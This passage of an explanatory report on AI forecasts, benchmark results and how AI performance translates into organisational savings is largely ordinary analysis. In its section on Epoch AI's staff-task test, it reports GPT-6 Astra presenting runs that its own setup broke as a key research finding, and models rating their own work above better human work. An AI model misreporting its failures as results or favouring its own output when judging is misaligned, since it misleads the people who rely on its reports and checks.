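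Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected the milestone 11 years earlier than the others did. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI's abilities than those at the leading AI companies. Company researchers see unreleased models, but they may also have chosen their jobs because they already expected rapid progress.

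### Why 2047 for tasks but 2116 for occupations

Respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2116, 69 years after the date for every task. Taken literally, this gap makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be very close to it.

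Besides confusion about physical work and adoption, the wording and order of the survey's questions are likely causes. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so the later date for occupations may partly reflect fear of wars or other disasters. The question about occupations also came after respondents had estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had thought of a job likely to be among the last to be automated. This probably made them more cautious about "all occupations" than people who were asked about "every task" without first considering specific jobs.

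Even specialists can confuse feasibility with adoption. In their review of AI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues describe the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment, which the survey had excluded.

The two forecasts are much closer at the early end. Respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027 for every task and by 2037 for every occupation. The survey is therefore fairly consistent about how soon an organisation might have to deal with such machines, but it doesn't really provide a central date.

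Long-range dates are also unstable. The forecast date for AI surpassing people at every task hardly moved between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, then jumped to 2047 within a year. Between those two surveys, *Forecasting AI Progress* asked some of the 2016 respondents again, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was so small that this could be chance. Dates for specific milestones moved much less. Across the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the dates moved one year earlier on average, though 11 moved later.

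### What the expert panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is broader than the researcher survey, with economists, policy researchers and people from industry as well as AI scientists. Its members regularly answer new questions, so it can track how opinions change. Most of its superforecasters qualified by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest by doing very well on a public forecasting site (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The questions in both were mainly about geopolitics.

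The Forecasting Research Institute reports that panellists were asked two questions about AGI in the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The first was how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists. The second was in which year that will happen, if it does. The questions used the demanding definition of AGI described earlier, which covers nearly all desk work.

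The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen, and 2050 as the middle date if it does. That "if" is easy to overlook. Multiplying each probability by 80% gives a rough idea of the overall chance:

| Panel agrees that AGI exists by | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% only around 2057. This date is approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers and may not come from the same people. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a middle date of 2047.

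The panel forecasts what its members will agree on, not what AI will be able to do. This is practical because a panel vote settles the question without anyone having to test AI in hundreds of occupations. But people could easily take a year or two to notice that AI meets the definition, or argue about it for longer. AI could therefore first meet the definition earlier than the panel's dates suggest.

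An earlier question of this type was misreported. *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results, gave a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI would outcompete any software engineer and find new cures for cancer by itself. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that panellists had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. A panellist who was certain that 23% of colleagues would choose "rapid" and 77% something slower would answer 23%, even if they thought the rapid scenario had no chance of happening. The institute corrected its description. The same critic objected that even the slowest scenario came close to AGI, which left sceptics with no suitable option.

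The panel's experts expect major effects before AGI. They gave a 70% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity, including 11% for an effect comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters had raised their expectations about twice as much as experts had since the panel first answered this question in the summer of 2025.

The 2050 date may no longer match what panellists would answer now. In the same wave, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached about eight hours in September 2026, by the rough conversion used earlier. Panellists also answered before this year's most famous results in mathematics. The ninth wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and other risks, so it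 didn't update the AGI dates.

### What company leaders expect

Leaders of AI companies give much earlier dates. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In November his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to the news site Digg.

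Anthropic has published an official forecast. In March 2025 it told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the forecast and is sceptical of it. The predicted period has now begun, and AI surpasses the best people in mathematics, but there is no comparable evidence for most of the other disciplines.

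Many employees share at least part of this view. In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The statement gives no date for this. Its signatories ask the US government to support work on ways to slow AI development deliberately.

| Who | When asked | What they expect | Date |
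|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| Panel experts | Spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters | Spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | AI level with Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
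| Hassabis | October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Legg | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | More than 50% before 2028 |

Different definitions explain some of the gap, but they can't easily explain all twenty years of it. Anthropic's definition has no cost limit, and the company could meet it with a model it never sells, while the panel's AGI has to be on the market at a limited price. Leaders also know about models that outsiders haven't seen, and an early date helps them attract the investors and staff they need. These influences are hard to separate in any single forecast, so the best check is how accurate such forecasts have been.

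### How the 2016 survey's milestones turned out

The first of the AI Impacts surveys, in 2016, is old enough for some of its dates to have passed. Its 352 respondents gave the following dates for a 50% chance:

| Milestone | Date with a 50% chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 2024 | Reached, about on time |
| Writing a high-school essay | 2026 | Reached in 2022 |
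| Driving a truck | 2027 | Not reached in general, though some driverless vehicles work in limited areas |
| Working in retail | 2031 | Not yet due |
| Writing a bestseller | 2049 | Not yet due |
| Working as a surgeon | 2053 | Not yet due |

The bar for translation was fairly low, since AI had to match a bilingual person with no training as a translator. AI reached the essay milestone about four years earlier than the experts had forecast. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, written in the year after chatbots began producing essays, looked at all 32 of the survey's milestones and concluded that the experts' forecasts of progress were "just right" overall.

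A date with a 50% chance should be too early about half of the time and too late the other half, so someone whose milestones all arrived before their dates would be forecasting badly. The forecasts can therefore be good even though some milestones came years early and others, such as folding laundry, hadn't arrived when Asterisk checked.

### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would perform by the end of 2025. The forecasting site AI Digest had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. They expected much faster progress than the researchers surveyed in 2023 did, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

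| Question | Value before the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
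| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters correctly expected AI to overtake the human experts' result on RE-Bench within the year. On this benchmark, the code the AI starts with scores 0 and the experts' result scores 1. The final score covers only five of the seven tasks.

The benchmark forecasts were good overall. Four of the five results were above the median forecast, but if forecasters were unbiased and the results independent, at least four would be above it about 19% of the time (6 ÷ 32). Two of the misses were larger than they look when measured in log-odds. On that scale, the Cybench score rose by 2.1, nearly twice the 1.1 that forecasters expected, and the SWE-bench Verified score rose by about half as much as they expected.

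Some forecasters underestimated Cybench because they thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores in hacking. Others thought the benchmark was hard and didn't extrapolate its trend. For SWE-bench Verified, several argued that companies train their models for it and that scores tend to climb quickly once they leave the bottom of the S-curve. Epoch AI considers these arguments sound and can't explain why the score stopped at about 81%.

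Revenue was the biggest surprise, growing almost fivefold when many respondents had expected it to double or triple. Part of the error came from the survey, which used an outdated figure for OpenAI as its baseline. With up-to-date figures, the companies' revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, so those respondents' growth estimates would have given at most $19 billion. The forecasters overestimated public concern about AI, perhaps because people who follow AI closely assumed that everyone else would soon be as worried as they were.

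The forecasters also predicted how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave only a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, but it did. They had reasoned that a model was unlikely to invent a new kind of threat. A model could also reach the high rating by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and the forecasters wrongly expected that this wouldn't happen.

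### Why forecasts for 2026 were mostly too slow

Nearly all the errors in forecasts for 2026 were underestimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts for the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, by a fairly small margin.

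Todd also scored the forecasts he made as a member of the expert panel. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he expected AI to score 23% by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most panellists forecast even lower scores on both tests.

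In the panel's eighth wave, experts expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview while the survey was still open, with more than seven months of the year left. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

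Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He had also thought in percentage points, which kept him from seeing how quickly a low benchmark score can rise. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved.

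Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd cites the *AI 2027* team's own estimate that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Lifland and colleagues have since calculated from METR's assessment that AI is now speeding up AI research as much as the scenario predicted it would five months from now. The scenario, which many readers considered extreme, has therefore been one of the more accurate forecasts.

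Economic effects are the main exception to the pattern. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. But AI use at work grew a little faster than expected. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, while most panellists had predicted 4%.

The pattern was somewhat different in an earlier forecasting tournament on AI. A researcher at Open Philanthropy found that its forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but slightly overestimated economic indicators. People have been surprised by benchmark scores for years, but by revenue only recently.

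### The failure to foresee AI's results in mathematics

The largest error was in mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

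Stronger forecasters were only slightly more accurate. The panel's experts gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd gave it a 7% chance of solving a major unsolved problem by the end of 2027. He had assumed that AI would find it much harder to come up with new ideas than to solve difficult problems with known answers. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

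The researchers surveyed in 2023 also got the order of fields wrong. They expected AI to install the wiring in a new house after 17 years, prove theorems worth publishing in top journals after 22, and solve a famous open problem after 27. AI has done the last two, while robots still fail at most household tasks. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was "computer and mathematical" work, with 91 answers. Only 56 chose a job in healthcare.

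An organisation that used this survey to predict which departments AI would affect first would have started with the wrong ones. The respondents may have judged difficulty by how hard the work is for people, or overrated the difficulty of work like their own. The organisation would have predicted better by considering whether a computer can check the results of each department's work.

### Company leaders' record

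In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* doubted that the 90% figure was true even inside Anthropic, the most generous reading of the prediction. *2025 in AI predictions* also judged the prediction false "in the relevant sense", because the number of lines is a poor measure of how much programming AI does. A reader asked whether Amodei might have meant the number of lines.

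AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven prominent predictions, and five had come due by September. Only the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 came true. The site counts the other four as missed: Amodei's prediction, the old one about radiologists, Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

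One hit out of five looks much worse than Todd's verdict that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The site deliberately selects the loudest predictions, which are probably bolder than average. It also treats a prediction that comes true four months late the same as one that never comes true. Todd instead considers how late the events were. He suggests that events that leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

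Anthropic's date for powerful AI, for example, was about 20 months away when the company announced it. Todd's rule multiplies that time by one to three, which gives a range from late 2026 to early 2030. But the rule comes from predictions about the next few months, mostly about programming, and there is no evidence yet that it works for a claim about most scientific disciplines.

### What the record can tell about the next forecast

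Correcting the next forecast by the size of the last error doesn't work. In the mathematics forecast of December 2024, researchers expected a famous problem to take about 29 years, but it took 23 months, so they were wrong by a factor of 15. The 2023 survey gave 24 years for "every task". Dividing that by 15 gives a date in mid-2025, when AI clearly couldn't do every task better and more cheaply than people.

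Forecasters also learn from their errors. Superforecasters had been among the groups predicting the slowest progress, but by the spring of 2026 they were giving earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and time horizons. They may now be about right or may have overcorrected. Todd forecast revenue of $225 billion for 2026, which he thinks may be too high.

The many forecasts that were too slow also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Most of them failed because progress sped up after 2024 and didn't slow down again. A forecaster who misjudged that would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and time horizons at once. If progress slows, the forecasts that now look best will probably all be too fast.

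A forecaster's accuracy over one year is weak evidence of their accuracy about dates decades away. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 and people who expected this later did about equally well at forecasting benchmark results for 2025. Some of them may hardly disagree about benchmarks. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, differ greatly on when AGI will come, largely because they disagree about how much a high benchmark score means for real work, which more benchmark results won't settle.

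The forecasts of small economic effects were correct, but they have the same weakness. A forecaster could have predicted little change by 2026 either because they thought AI would remain too weak to matter or because they thought companies would be slow to adopt a very capable AI. Both forecasts count as equally accurate, but the first reason was wrong, and if the second is right, large effects could still follow as companies catch up.

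## From beating people on tests to doing an organisation's work

An AI model can do better than professionals on a test and still save an organisation very little work. A test normally gives the model one well-defined task and everything needed to complete it. In an organisation, the same task is part of a messier assignment, the assignment is part of somebody's job, and the job depends on other people, software and rules. AI can lose some of its advantage at each of these levels.

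| Stage | In contract review | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean task | Find the problems in one contract | The AI misses some of them |
| Messy assignment | First find the right version, the emails that changed it and the company's usual terms | The AI lacks context, or its mistakes add up over many steps |
| Whole job | Also advise managers, negotiate with suppliers and answer for the result | Checking the AI takes time, and some tasks are beyond it |
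| Changed organisation | Fit the AI's work into what finance, suppliers and insurers do | Systems don't connect, or nobody gives the AI permission to act |

### Clean tasks

The best-known test of AI on professional work is GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). Experts in each occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or declare a tie. In the first results, the best model won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025, and the best model in a later update reached about 74%.

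These figures make AI look slightly better than it is, because they count ties in its favour. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties and each side won half of the rest, the AI would score 60%, and so would the professionals if ties counted in their favour instead. Still, a score of 70.9% means the experts preferred the professional's work in 29.1% of comparisons.

More recent results compare AI models only with each other, so they can't show how far today's models are ahead of human professionals. The *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a ranking by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the same tasks. In late November 2026 it put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 1,830. On the usual scale for such rankings, a 36-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons, and the two models' margins of error overlap.

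One task shows how much the instructions help the AI. It has to draw a stage plan for a touring band, and the brief lists who sings, who uses in-ear monitors, where the drummer's loudspeaker goes and how to number the outputs. A real sound technician would have to get most of this from the band, whose members might disagree.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested AI on a much wider range of work. They took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation, and had 41 language models complete examples of them. Workers with relevant experience rated the answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would judge them. A 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without changes, an 8 that it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 that it is better. Across all models, 60% of answers got at least a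 7, 49.7% at least an 8, and 27% a 9.

Success rates ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair. The researchers left out purely physical tasks, so the second figure doesn't show whether AI can do physical repairs. They also left out tasks on which AI was expected to save less than 10% of the time; GPT-4, an older model, was used to estimate this. The results therefore probably overstate how well AI would do across all work.

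The paper's title refers to two ways in which AI could improve. In a crashing wave, AI quickly goes from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, it gets gradually better at almost everything. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide. When tasks were ten times as long, AI's success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points, from 60% to 53%. On the invented curve used earlier to explain METR's time horizons, the same increase in length would lower it from 50% to 12%.

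This helps to explain two results that seem to contradict each other. The length of task that AI could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, even faster than METR's recent figure, yet the success rate rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. When task length hardly affects success, a small rise in the success rate is enough to double the length of task that AI can complete at a given rate. A short doubling time therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AI is about to take over a type of work.

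On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will do 88% to 97% of the tasks at least minimally well by 2030, depending on their length, and 78% to 91% of them better than an average worker. The failure rate has been halving roughly every two and a half years, so a 30% failure rate would fall to about 7.5% in five years.

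Mertens and colleagues regard this projection as an upper bound, because growth in computing power and improvements in methods may slow. But their data end in 2025, and AI has improved faster on several other measures since then, so the projection could be too low.

### Messy assignments

AI succeeds much less often when it has to deliver a finished project. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. Human evaluators count the AI's work as a success only if it is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The best AI succeeded at 2.5% of projects when the index appeared. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 succeeded at 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

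The failures can be hard to spot. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but on closer inspection the prongs were crude. For a bathroom renovation, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of the room, but its 3D model was misshapen.

How long a project takes a person did not predict whether AI would succeed at it. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. METR's time horizons are therefore a poor guide to which of an organisation's projects AI can do.

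AI also struggles when it has to find the information it needs. Artificial Analysis (2026) designed AA-Briefcase to resemble long office projects, in which the relevant facts must be found among thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. In the first results, Claude Fable 5 did best but met every requirement in only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the requirements, as The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports.

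An AI that scores 3% may still get most of the work right. If a task has 20 requirements and the AI meets each of them 84% of the time, it meets all 20 only 3% of the time (0.84²⁰). Somebody would still have to find the three or so mistakes in each task.

In November 2026, Epoch AI published a test of six models on work its own staff do. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard for an employee on any task. Graders checked the work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two models score about the same on the ECI, so an organisation that used that index to choose between them would have missed this difference.

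Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and overlook the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which suggests that AI may be unreliable at checking work done by AI.

Some of the mistakes were strange. In the October round, which had 11 tasks according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models. It allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues also warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, since the remaining requirements may be the hardest.

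No model met the standard on any task, but Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a tester drops tasks once AI can do them, the test will only include tasks that AI fails, however much AI improves.

### Mistakes over many steps

Small error rates add up when each step depends on the one before, as in the earlier example of a 100-step task. An AI that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

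A checker can greatly improve the chance of getting every step right. Suppose it catches 90% of the mistakes at each step, and the AI then tries again with the same 98% chance of success. The chance of getting a step right rises to 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.98 = 99.76%, and the chance of getting all 20 right rises to 95%. The benefit depends on how good the checker is, when it checks and whether the AI can correct its mistakes.

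| Checking | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Catches half of the mistakes at each step | 81% |
| Catches 90% of the mistakes at each step | 95% |
| Catches 90%, but the second try works only half of the time | 80% |
| Catches 90% of faulty results at the end, and the AI starts again once | 87% |

AI often fails at the same task twice, as GPT-5 did on about a third of METR's roughly two-hour tasks. A person then has to do the task, so the organisation needs to keep someone who can.

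The checker may also approve bad work. The Center for AI Safety found that RLI results improved when a second AI reviewed the work as a demanding client would. But an AI that replaced the human evaluators approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people approved 6.3%, so at least 65% of the work it approved was not good enough. The researchers had calibrated this AI judge on older models, and it became unreliable when the models improved. An organisation that uses AI as a checker would have to recalibrate it against human judgement with every new model.

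Multiplying success rates in this way is misleading for many office tasks. If a 15-hour task were ten 90-minute tasks in a row, an AI with a 60% success rate on each would complete all ten only 0.6% of the time. But the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted gives a success rate of more than 50% for tasks of that length. Presumably many long tasks have parts that don't depend on each other, or managers accept a long document with a few small flaws. The calculation is most useful for processes in which one wrong number spoils everything after it, such as closing a company's books at the end of the month.

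### Whole jobs

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Mollick (2026) thinks Anthropic's newest model is almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He points out that this excludes most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

Radiology is an example of the difference between beating people on a test and doing their job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Reading scans is only one of a radiologist's tasks. Ten years have now passed, and radiologists are still in short supply.

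AI can speed up the reading of scans without reducing the need for radiologists. Suppose, using invented figures, that radiologists spend 40% of their time reading scans and AI halves that time. Each radiologist can then handle 25% more patients (1 ÷ 0.8). If the number of patients grows by 30% over the same period, hospitals need 4% more radiologists than before (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04).

Training a radiologist in the United States takes about five years after medical school. If hospitals there had followed Hinton's advice and stopped taking trainees in 2016, they would have had no newly trained radiologists since 2021.

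However, radiologists may have been unusually well placed. A doctor normally has to sign the report, and demand for scans was growing. Many of the AI products look only for particular findings, such as a bleed in the brain, whereas a general model can also read the patient's history and draft the report. A job without that legal protection or growing demand could shrink much faster, as travel agents' work did.

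### Changed organisations

An organisation might gain little from AI that does a whole job well if the work before and after that job stays the same. Suppose lawyers take four days to review a contract, which then waits nine days for approval from the finance department. If AI reviews the contract in an hour, the review takes about 99% less time, but the whole process takes only 31% less, about nine days instead of 13. To gain more, the company has to change how finance approves contracts, and perhaps replace old software that can't exchange data with the AI.

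The AI also needs permission to act. Somebody has to decide whether it may read personal data, change a customer's record or send an offer that binds the company. If a manager must approve all its actions, the AI can work only as fast as the manager can approve them.

Most large companies don't seem to have turned AI into higher profits yet. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports an analysis by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, which found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were flat at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. AI could still be helping some of these companies, because competition may force them to pass their savings on to customers, and a few very successful users would hardly affect an average across 493 companies.

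### Estimating how much work AI would save

An organisation can make a rough estimate of its own savings by counting hours:

hours saved = H × a × b × c × (s − k)

- *H* is the total number of hours a team works.
- *a* is the share of those hours spent on tasks that AI might do.
- *b* is the share of these tasks for which the AI can get the information it needs.
- *c* is the share of the remaining tasks that the organisation allows AI to do.
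- *s* is the share of the AI's work that is good enough to use.
- *k* is the time it takes to check the AI's work, as a share of the time it takes to do the work by hand.

Suppose a contracts team works 1,000 hours a month and spends 60% of them on reviews. The AI can get the necessary files for 70% of the reviews, and company policy lets it handle 80% of those. That leaves 336 hours of reviews for the AI. If 75% of its reviews are good enough and checking each one takes a quarter of the original time, the team saves 336 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 168 hours, or about 17% of its time.

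| What changes | Hours saved per month |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 168 |
| The AI's success rate rises from 75% to 90% | 218 |
| Checking time falls from 25% to 10% | 218 |
| The AI can get the files for 90% of reviews instead of 70% | 216 |
| All three | 346 |

In this example, the company would gain about as much from organising its files as from a much better model, and it could start organising them now.

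If *s* is lower than *k*, the AI takes up more of the team's time than it saves. That would happen with the RLI's best success rate of 15.8% and a checking time of 25%. The formula is somewhat too pessimistic because it treats inadequate work as worthless, when a flawed draft can still be a useful start. But it also leaves out the price of the AI and the effort of setting it up.

The values of *s* and *k* have to come from the organisation's own work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a simple way to measure AI's success, which is to pick tasks that people do regularly, see how well AI does them, and repeat the test as models improve. When the researcher Anson Ho tried this on his own job in February, AI failed at every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

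The contracts team could give the AI the original files for ten reviews that its lawyers have finished. Other lawyers would then grade both versions without knowing which was which. They would also time their checks of the AI's versions to give the team its value of *k*.

### Falling costs

These obstacles reduce what an organisation gains from AI, but the falling cost of AI makes more uses worthwhile. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as the fall for lithium batteries.

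One example is a test of PhD-level science questions. In January 2025, scoring 75% cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. That is a 750-fold fall, whereas the average rate of decline would give at most a 47-fold fall over the same period, so an organisation shouldn't expect every task to get cheaper that quickly.

The cost of using the best model available doesn't necessarily fall. On the RLI, the Center for AI Safety limited spending to $50 a project for most models but allowed $150 for Fable 5, which is more expensive to run.

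Human checking doesn't get cheaper as fast as AI does, so it limits how far a project's total cost can fall. Suppose a project costs $150 for the AI and $100 for a person to check the result. If the price of AI work of the same quality falls 13-fold a year, the total falls from $250 to about $112 after one year and $101 after two, when nearly all the cost is the person's time. Cheaper AI can reduce that time a little, for instance if several AI reviewers look for mistakes first. It also lets companies do work they now skip, such as reviewing every contract instead of a sample.

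### Growth and employment

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public how AI will affect the US economy. The median forecast in each group was annual growth of 2.5%, compared with about 1.7% to 2% in typical forecasts by governments and companies.

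Respondents also forecast what would happen if AI progressed slowly, moderately or rapidly by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and is as cheap and reliable as they are. Experts expected the economy to grow about 4% a year in that case, while economists taken alone expected 3.5%. At 3.5%, the economy doubles in about 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. The experts also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or ten million lost jobs, to AI.

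These effects are large, but they seem modest for machines that can do most things better than people. The economists pointed to the slow spread of earlier technologies, an ageing population and possible infrastructure shortages. People who expect much faster growth argue that AI could automate research as well as production, so that each advance would speed up the next. Karger and colleagues cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimates that realistic near-term adoption would raise annual productivity growth by only about 0.07 percentage points.

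Employment data don't yet show whether AI is replacing workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to that of other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree about the economy mainly because they expect different effects from highly capable AI, and less because they expect different rates of AI progress. In an invented example, two economists both give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect 2% growth without it. With rapid progress, one expects 3% growth and the other 10%, so their overall forecasts are 2.3% and 4.4%. Two other economists both expect 2% growth without rapid progress and 3% with it, but one gives it a 10%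 chance and the other 50%, so their forecasts are nearly the same, at 2.1% and 2.5%. Evidence of what happens in organisations once they have very capable AI would therefore resolve more of the disagreement than more accurate forecasts of AI's abilities.

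## What corporate leaders say they worry about

Executives and company directors mostly see AI as an opportunity. When surveyed about its risks, they rank cyberattacks and data leaks first. Surveys seldom include direct questions about AI that outperforms people, so most of the evidence on that concern comes from leaders' answers about related topics, such as jobs and control over AI, and from the risks that companies are legally required to disclose.

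### Opportunity first, then cybersecurity

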